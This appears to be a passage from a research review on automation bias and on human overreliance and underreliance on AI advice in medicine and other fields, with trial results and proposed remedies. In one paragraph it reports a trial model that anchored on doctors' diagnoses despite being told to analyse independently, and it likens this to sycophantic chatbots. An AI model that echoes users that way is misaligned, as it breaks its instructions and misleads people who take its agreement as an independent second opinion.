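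*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap Inc. Some learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", while others had standard training in its features. But the first group also used a different procedure for working with AI in pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the procedure.

These results are in tension with *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which argues that language models contribute to overreliance most fundamentally through the humanlike qualities of their output. One possible explanation is that many people already have a settled view of AI that a short video or a new voice won't change. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), for instance, many users described an AI that helped them solve problems as a reliable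 instrument rather than a partner. This is also evidence against Petruzella's claim that users treat chatbots as informants, at least if the claim is extended to all AI systems.

Another explanation is that most of these experiments changed how AI was presented but not the kind of answers it gave. Theta wrote the same fluent paragraphs whichever video people had seen. Jones and colleagues changed the form of the advice, and on the last question of their third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of people while hints persuaded 17%. But conversations also contain arguments, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their humanlike form.

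None of these experiments on presentation varied how accurate the AI was. Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, plan an experiment that would come closer. They will show 180 participants conflicting answers from an AI and a human. They will tell some participants that the AI is more accurate, others that the human is, and the rest nothing about accuracy. If people go by accuracy alone, they should favor the more accurate source equally strongly whether it is the AI or the human.

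## Experiments on automation bias

The people in most of those experiments had little to go on besides the AI's answer. Researchers on automation bias study why pilots and doctors often miss an automated aid's mistakes, even though they could often catch them using gauges, scans and their years of training.

### A simulated cockpit

The research began in aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported a flight-simulation experiment in which all the students had accurate gauges and some also had a computer that announced events and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but the researchers had programmed it to miss some events and give wrong recommendations about others.

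Students with the computer noticed far fewer of the events it missed than students with only the gauges. Many also followed its wrong recommendations, although the gauges contradicted them. Both groups could see the same gauges, so having the computer must have changed how students used them. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, quotes the researchers' explanation that automated cues seem to make people less likely to seek out other information or think hard about it.

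Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a more specific explanation in 2010, after reviewing studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished automation bias from complacency, the tendency to lean on an automated system, but traced both to how people divide their attention (summarized in Okumura, 2026, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*). People with several tasks pay less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling, so they skip checks most often when they are busy.

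Watching less closely when an aid is present can be a sensible use of attention. Suppose an aid announces 95% of engine faults, and a pilot who watches the gauges closely notices 90%, whether or not the aid does. Together they could catch 99.5%. A pilot who is busy navigating might notice only 40% of the faults that the aid misses. The two would still catch 97%, more than either would alone. But in an experiment that counted only the faults the aid missed, the pilot's detection rate would fall from 90% to 40%.

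Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, so competing tasks can't fully explain it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the difficulty of checking an aid's output may also matter.

### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

A mammogram is harder to read than a gauge. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but really chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

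| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The gaps between accuracy with right suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones are larger than the harm the wrong ones did, because the right ones presumably helped. For example, if the least experienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

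In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A reader has some reason to be reassured when a good detector flags nothing, but these cancers were just as visible with the AI as without it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

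Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a randomized study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations didn't eliminate the effect.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Advice can also influence people who don't adopt it outright. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have seen. Rosbach and colleagues measured it separately from automation bias in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI model's estimates in view. In each round, they had ten seconds each for half of the images.

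The errors came from a real model rather than being planted by the researchers. The model had been trained on only one of the several image collections they used, and it made substantial errors on about half of the images.

Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a 25% threshold, the share of tumor cells that a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. They called an estimate right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert was right when working alone but wrong after seeing the AI's estimate, which was also wrong. In 29 others, the AI's advice led an expert to correct a mistake. The 7% is within the 6% to 11% range that they cite from earlier medical studies. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since an expert who says 24% one day might say 26% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without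 AI, so the experiment can't show how many.

To measure anchoring, the researchers calculated how much each number contributed to the final estimate. The experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. If an expert first said 20% and the AI said 40%, the final estimate would be about 29%. If the true figure was 20%, this would count as automation bias, even though the expert gave the AI's number less than half the weight, because 29% is on the wrong side of the threshold.

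A weight of 0.44 isn't necessarily too high, since the best weight would be 0.5 if the expert and the AI were equally accurate and their errors were independent. The AI's advice also reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But the experts moved toward the AI's estimate whether or not that made their own more accurate. This resembles what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, in which people follow advice in the wrong cases.

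Under time pressure, the average weight people gave the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, as expected under the attention account. Automation bias occurred 19 times in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it.

### Bad advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's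 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Graders scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores weight all six cases equally, and the errors did harm only in the three cases where the researchers planted them, the difference on those three was about 28 points. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training didn't prevent the harm, but not whether training reduced it.

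Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a language model's own errors. Forty-six doctors who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

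CORA helped overall, raising the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But how they responded to its advice depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one passage supported it:

| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

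When a cited passage seemed supportive, the doctors were almost as likely to give up a right answer as to correct a wrong one. They did check the citations, which people usually regard as a safeguard, but a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct.

Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random, so the citations may not have caused all of this difference. A more plausible wrong answer could both make a passage look supportive and make a doctor doubt the right answer. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions.

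### Rejecting good advice

In the same data, the doctors made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong and they had been right, but failed to correct their own answer in 61 of the 171 cases in which CORA was right and they had been wrong. Always following CORA would have made them right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6%.

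When no passage seemed supportive, their caution protected 23 of 25 right answers, but it also led them to keep 33 wrong answers that CORA could have corrected. They couldn't easily have known this, since nobody told them how accurate CORA was or which answers were right.

Other studies have found similar underreliance:

- *Radiologists.* *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but giving them its output brought no average improvement. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight.
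- *Pathologists.* The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first judgment, whether or not the advice was right.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial with a language model, in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources and 74% for those with conventional resources alone. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself.

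The doctors may have ignored good advice, or they may never have received it. A doctor who asks only about the side effects of a drug won't get the diagnosis that GPT-4 would have given after reading the whole case. Goh and colleagues suggested both ineffective prompting and the dismissal of correct suggestions as explanations, but the trial tested neither.

A later trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and made sure that the model analyzed each one in full. It gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs and commented on the differences. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's analysis after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly more than the doctors who used it. So doctors can sometimes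 make good use of a model's advantage, although comparing separate trials can't show exactly why the results differed. Among doctors who gave their own analysis first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis, but fell in 8%.

### Human-AI teams on average

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* gives their main results. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical human-AI team would beat about 74% of the scores of people working alone, but only about 41% of the scores of the better partner working alone (50% would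 be a tie).

These findings are compatible. If a doctor is right 75% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 85%, the pair does better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, and to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI. This may be because people who know more than the AI are better at judging when to follow it.

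According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together. The trial by Everett and colleagues neither confirms nor refutes this, because the AI's lead over the doctors who used it could have been due to chance.

Much less evidence exists about clinicians who use language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies published by June 2025. In the two that reported comparable scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, AI assistance raised scores by an average of 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 9.1). But the result of another such study would probably fall anywhere between 32 points worse and 41 points better. Two other studies measured diagnostic accuracy,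 and their combined result was too imprecise to show whether AI helped. Clinicians with AI didn't always outperform AI alone. Bokov and colleagues, citing a second meta-analysis from 2026, note that clinicians with AI do better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but that results vary widely and the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

Models have improved greatly since most of these trials. This probably makes AI assistance more valuable, but it also means people lose more when they reject good advice.

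### What planted errors can't show

Researchers can plant errors in AI advice to show that bad advice causes people to make mistakes, but these experiments don't measure how much harm an AI system does in practice, mainly because the planted errors are so frequent. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten mammograms were wrong. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the cases came with flawed recommendations.

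Suppose radiologists are right 80% of the time alone, 90% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, their overall accuracy is:

90% − 50% × *e*

When 30% of the AI's advice is wrong, the radiologists are right 75% of the time and would do better without it. When 2% is wrong, they are right 89% of the time, so the AI helps a great deal. They are equally susceptible to bad advice in both cases. The AI does more good than harm as long as less than 20% of its advice is wrong.

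Real error rates can be much lower than those in the experiments. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Adopting its wrong advice harmed pathologists' performance in only 12 readings.

Those 12 readings are 0.2% of the total but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. Similarly, doctors gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, which is 2.3% of all their decisions but 35% of those in which they could have made this mistake. In both cases, the smaller percentage is a better guide to the total harm, and the larger one is a better guide to how well people catch errors.

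The frequent errors in these experiments might also make participants suspicious. If so, the experiments underestimate how often people would follow a wrong answer from a system that is almost always right. The attention account supports the same conclusion, since people have less reason to keep checking such a system.

Planted errors may also occur in different cases from real ones. An AI's real errors are often in hard cases that a doctor might get wrong anyway. Bad advice then does less additional harm, but the doctor is also less likely to notice it. Using a model's own errors avoids this problem, but there may be too few of them for a precise estimate, as in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

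Doctors in these experiments also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics. Researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, but couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against widespread copying, but a few harmful changes among many notes would be hard to detect this way.

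Measures of reliance can fail to show whether advice is useful. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that evaluations of clinical AI focus too much on trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task. For example, a doctor might agree with every correct infection warning but gain nothing, because each one arrives after treatment has started.

### Instruments, people and conversation

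The computer in the simulated cockpit announced events and recommended actions, and there is no reason to think the students took it for a person. Doctors also sometimes follow wrong readings from ordinary medical devices. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity and can print a suggested diagnosis. When the machine wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases.

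Regarding an AI system as an instrument doesn't by itself prevent automation bias, and may even contribute to it. An instrument's good record justifies relying on it, but also gives people a reason to stop watching it. Laboratories therefore check their instruments on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. A doctor who thinks of an AI system as an instrument may never do anything similar.

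Believing that advice comes from a person doesn't seem to make much difference either. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

Still, conversation could add to the problem regardless of what people think the system is. Okumura argues that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, and that the model sounds the same on every subject, including those its user can't check. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations were more persuasive than bare hints. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

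A conversational system can also base its answer on the user's, as sycophantic chatbots do. Everett and colleagues found signs that their AI was anchoring on the doctors' diagnoses. Across the 58 cases they examined, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it analyzed the case before seeing the doctor's view, and 48% of the time when the doctor went first. The researchers had instructed it to analyze each case independently. A doctor who took this agreement for an independent second opinion would be too confident.

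Conversation lets doctors ask an AI for its reasons and challenge them, which they can't do with a gauge, but many don't. In the group that gave their own analysis first, 14 of 43 doctors never wrote anything to the AI beyond what the trial required, yet all 14 changed some of their answers after reading its analysis.

These experiments don't show how much conversation adds to automation bias, and Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes it more likely. Accuracy fell more with the bare ratings in the mammogram study than with ChatGPT's flawed recommendations in Pakistan, but the tasks, the doctors and the share of errors all differed. A direct test would give some doctors a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and others the same diagnosis in a conversation, then compare how many in each group caught the error.

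## Trials of ways to correct overreliance and underreliance

The doctors who used CORA made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, so a remedy that only makes people more suspicious could do harm. This table uses invented figures to show the difference between less reliance and better reliance. The figures are based on the assumption that people who reject advice answer wrongly if the advice was right and correctly if it was wrong.

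| Invented figures | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Accuracy if half the advice is wrong | Accuracy if 10% of the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Less reliance | 70% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| Better reliance | 90% | 40% | 75% | 87% |

Both remedies reduce acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points, so a trial that measured only this wouldn't show the difference between them. The remedy that reduces all reliance looks harmless when half the advice is wrong, because the gains from rejecting wrong advice offset the losses from rejecting correct advice. It does a lot of damage when the AI is more accurate, because more of the rejected advice is correct.

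### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing functions* are designs that make people think before they can accept advice, for example by making them answer first. Recent results are mostly discouraging. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own analysis first did no better than doctors who saw the AI's analysis first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of the three forcing designs tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations.

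Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested asking people questions about an AI's plan instead of having them give their own answer first. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to say what a step in the plan assumed, some had to say what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

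People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and according to the paper's abstract, this question reduced overreliance most effectively. But the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with people who had no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks suggested that the question about assumptions made people's feedback less accurate. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although those who answered it missed the most errors.

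The main evidence for forcing designs comes from an older study, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while those given forcing designs had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

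When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs, but overall accuracy was about the same (56% and 57%). These averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so people probably followed wrong advice less often partly because they relied less on all advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

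Answering first could also make people cling to their answers. In a visual puzzle experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. Switching less when confident is reasonable if confident people are usually right, but otherwise it leads to underreliance.

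### Explanations

Cohen and colleagues also produced some of the best evidence that explanations help. Eighty people answered ten logic questions from a law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right about six of them. People who saw only its answers agreed with 63% of the right ones, and found the correct answer themselves 28% of the time when it was wrong. People who also saw its explanations agreed with 89% of its right answers, and found the correct answer themselves 48% of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answers and 60% for the AI alone. So the explanations reduced both overreliance and underreliance, although each group had only 20 people.

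The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84% of its right answers and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. Those who instead saw the probability that an AI gave to each option agreed with 76% of its right answers and corrected 38% of its wrong ones, though these differences could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment, 27 people became more confident but no more accurate when they saw the AI's explanation after its answer.

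One plausible reason for the difference is the effort of checking. A reader can compare an argument about a short passage with the passage itself, but checking a description of a visual pattern may be as hard as solving the puzzle. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed this kind of account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which describes reliance as a matter of weighing effort against benefits. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance across their five studies (731 participants) only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, following a route marked through a maze is easier than finding one.

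Explanations that don't make an AI's answers easier to check can still persuade people to accept them. In the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which also used law school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers whether those were right or wrong. Cohen and colleagues reused expert-written explanations from that experiment with a fourth group, whose accuracy was only 55.5%. The quality of the explanations, as well as the type of task, therefore seems to matter.

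*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject incorrect ones. Such explanations would reduce underreliance and leave overreliance unchanged.

### Confidence displays and warnings

People could use an AI's stated confidence to decide which answers to doubt. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a user 75% of the time. If 95% of the answers the AI marks "confident" are right, and 65% of an equal number it marks "unsure", the user can follow the confident answers, use their own judgment on the rest, and be right 85% of the time. But if the marks are unrelated to accuracy, the same strategy makes the user right 77.5% of the time, compared with 80% if they always follow the AI.

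Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested displays of an AI's uncertainty with 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. People saw its uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word, or saw no uncertainty. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

The word-by-word display increased agreement with the AI from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. The step-by-step display left agreement about the same but made people less likely to open links or search the web, perhaps because it seemed to do the checking for them. The researchers deliberately didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and they note that such estimates are often overconfident, so the results may reflect the quality of the estimates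 more than the effect of showing them.

People may also fail to use good estimates. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw probabilities were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers then tested a simple rule on the same data. It accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's. It was right 69.5% of the time. They devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do worse on new puzzles, but the result suggests that the display contained useful information that people missed.

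Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Everyone answered each question before seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong half the time. Some people saw the advice with its least certain words highlighted, some saw it with a one-sentence warning to verify the information, and some saw a version that argued for an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the AI on a logic question switched to its answer.

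| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a warning | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting uncertain words and withholding the answer both seem to have reduced reliance, although the drops in acceptance of right advice could be due to chance. Only the warning seems to have improved reliance. This is surprising, since the same warning appeared with every piece of advice and so gave no clue about which advice was wrong. Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind, and one or two could easily look significant by chance. The warning's advantage also didn't clearly appear in their other task, estimating the number of beans in a jar.

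Stating doubt in words has also had mixed results. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers without making them more accurate. If a chatbot hedges every answer, the hedges don't help users tell which answers to doubt more.

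### Learning from the system's errors

Training could show people examples of a system's mistakes so that they learn when to doubt it. For instance, a hospital might show doctors that its AI usually misreads scans of pregnant patients. In principle, the doctors should then rely on the AI more appropriately, because they would have no new reason to doubt its readings of other patients' scans.

This remedy has much less direct evidence than the others, at least with language models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends teaching users how outputs can be flawed and giving them simple summaries of expected performance, but it doesn't test either.

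The closest evidence comes from studies of feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned an adviser's track record only when they found out the right answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of a model's advice depended more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence. But learning how accurate a system is in general changes how much people rely on it overall, without teaching them which of its answers are wrong.

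Telling people an AI's error rate may not be enough to correct how much they rely on it. Cohen and colleagues told the 27 people in their smaller experiment that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants were right 37% of the time on their own and only 50% after seeing the AI's answers. They would probably have done much better by always following it. Everyone was told the AI's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether telling them helped.

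The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) notes that people's early interactions with AI shape how they use it later. Users of a system that happens to do well in its first week might therefore need more training on its errors than users of one that fails early.

### Making users answer for their decisions

The clearest recent success came from asking users to give reasons for their decisions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had university students write a short research proposal and then gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the rest had planted flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

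Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the other students. They accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86% compared with 81%), but that difference could be due to chance. These results are very close to the "better reliance" row in the invented table.

The reasons students gave were often poor. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments like "worth adding", and one defended the made-up theory with "extra evidence always nice". Most students who rejected an illogical interpretation of the results identified what was wrong with it, but many rejected other flawed suggestions merely as unnecessary. So the requirement may have worked partly by making students pause, but it couldn't give them knowledge they lacked.

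The students also took part anonymously, so nobody could hold them to what they wrote. The trial therefore tests having to give reasons more than being accountable. Evidence about accountability goes back to a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and consider more information, which reduces automation bias. Considering more information should help people accept right advice as well as reject wrong advice, since the information can support the AI, but the summary doesn't report results for right and wrong advice separately.

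Paying people to be accurate may do little to correct overreliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit ignorance when they could get an AI's answer, and that paying them for accuracy didn't change this.

Having a real stake in the task may reduce overreliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no automation bias, and in all four, experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers who had no stake in the task. But experts also know more, so we can't tell from this pattern how much their motivation matters.

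### Which approach has the better evidence

Error rates, confidence displays and error training treat AI as an instrument whose accuracy people can learn. In these trials, they have the weakest evidence of improving reliance, partly because the confidence estimates were often poor and partly because hardly anyone has tested the training. Cohen and colleagues' analysis suggests that a fixed rule may use good confidence estimates better than people do.

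Adding explanations to AI advice presents the AI as a speaker who gives reasons. The evidence for explanations is strongest when users can easily check them, as in Vasconcelos's five studies and Cohen's experiment with logic questions. But users who can check an explanation don't have to take the AI's word. When they can't check the reasons, explanations tend to make them accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice. These trials therefore give little support to relying on AI as a speaker who vouches for its answers.

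Forcing designs and required reasons act on the user and rest on few assumptions about what the AI is. Required reasons produced the clearest result, but in only one trial, with students. Forcing designs have a longer but mixed record. For now, a hospital would do best to make the AI's answers easy to check, for instance by showing the relevant part of a scan, and then test whether asking doctors for reasons helps further.

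Most of these remedies target overreliance. Among them, only the explanations for logic questions clearly increased acceptance of right advice more than they increased acceptance of wrong advice.

### Time, habit and missing answers

The AI's advice was wrong unusually often in these trials, as in many experiments on automation bias. Half of the advice was wrong in the experiments by Tao, Bo and Villavicencio and their colleagues, and 40% in Cohen's main comparisons. As in the invented table, frequent errors make relying less on the AI look less harmful. On Bo's logic questions, withholding the answer reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 19 percentage points and of right advice by 8. Taken at face value, these figures mean that withholding the answer would improve people's decisions about whether to follow the AI only if more than about 30% of its advice were wrong.

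These corrections also take time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who had to give reasons typically took about five minutes to decide, compared with two for the others. That is about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. At that rate, a doctor who handled 100 AI suggestions a day would spend an extra 37 minutes on them. In Bo's bean-counting task, people whose advice didn't state an answer spent nearly twice as much time on it, relative to their first attempt, as people with ordinary advice.

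Most of the trials also lasted a single session. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every day. Written reasons could similarly turn into stock phrases, and some students had already given the same reason, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion.

One study followed people for longer, but it tested what they had learned, not whether they still resisted wrong advice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) had 552 American adults practice judging health claims. Some saw the AI's answer before the evidence, and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without the AI. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better, and may have done slightly worse.

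Finally, researchers can tell right advice from wrong only when they know the right answer. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced people's opinions most when people saw them before reading user reviews, and often changed nothing when they came afterward. Putting the reviews first reduces the AI's influence, but researchers couldn't judge whether this was an improvement because there was no correct opinion to compare with. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests asking instead whether people achieved their goals, sometimes days or weeks later. That could work for the woman with the fever, whose laboratory result will arrive soon. It is harder for someone who asked a chatbot whether to change jobs, because nobody will find out how the other choice would have gone.

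## Evidence from deployed systems and the rules that govern them

In clinics and courts, unlike in many experiments, AI systems make errors at their natural rate and people use the same system for months. The evidence is best where someone records the outcome of every use, as breast-screening programs do.

### A tool for reading mammograms

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening program. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this method or AI-supported reading (final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

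The researchers followed the women for two years to find out which reassuring results were wrong. They counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000).

A Lancet press release, carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), describes this as a 12% reduction due to AI, but the trial doesn't establish that. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they ruled out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. The result is still valuable because the AI reduced the radiologists'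 reading work by 44%.

The evidence that the AI helped radiologists find more cancers is stronger. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of the 355 in the other group (73.8%), with the same specificity of 98.5%. But random groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more, and only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, which leaves 65 extra cancers in the AI group. Some of these might otherwise have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. Chance could also explain part of the difference. Without those 65, the AI group's figure would be 273 of 355, or 77%. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants to follow the same women through later screening rounds, which should help explain the extra cancers.

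Such a record takes a long time to build. Sánchez notes that after the first 80,033 women, screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that could still, but only barely, have been due to chance.

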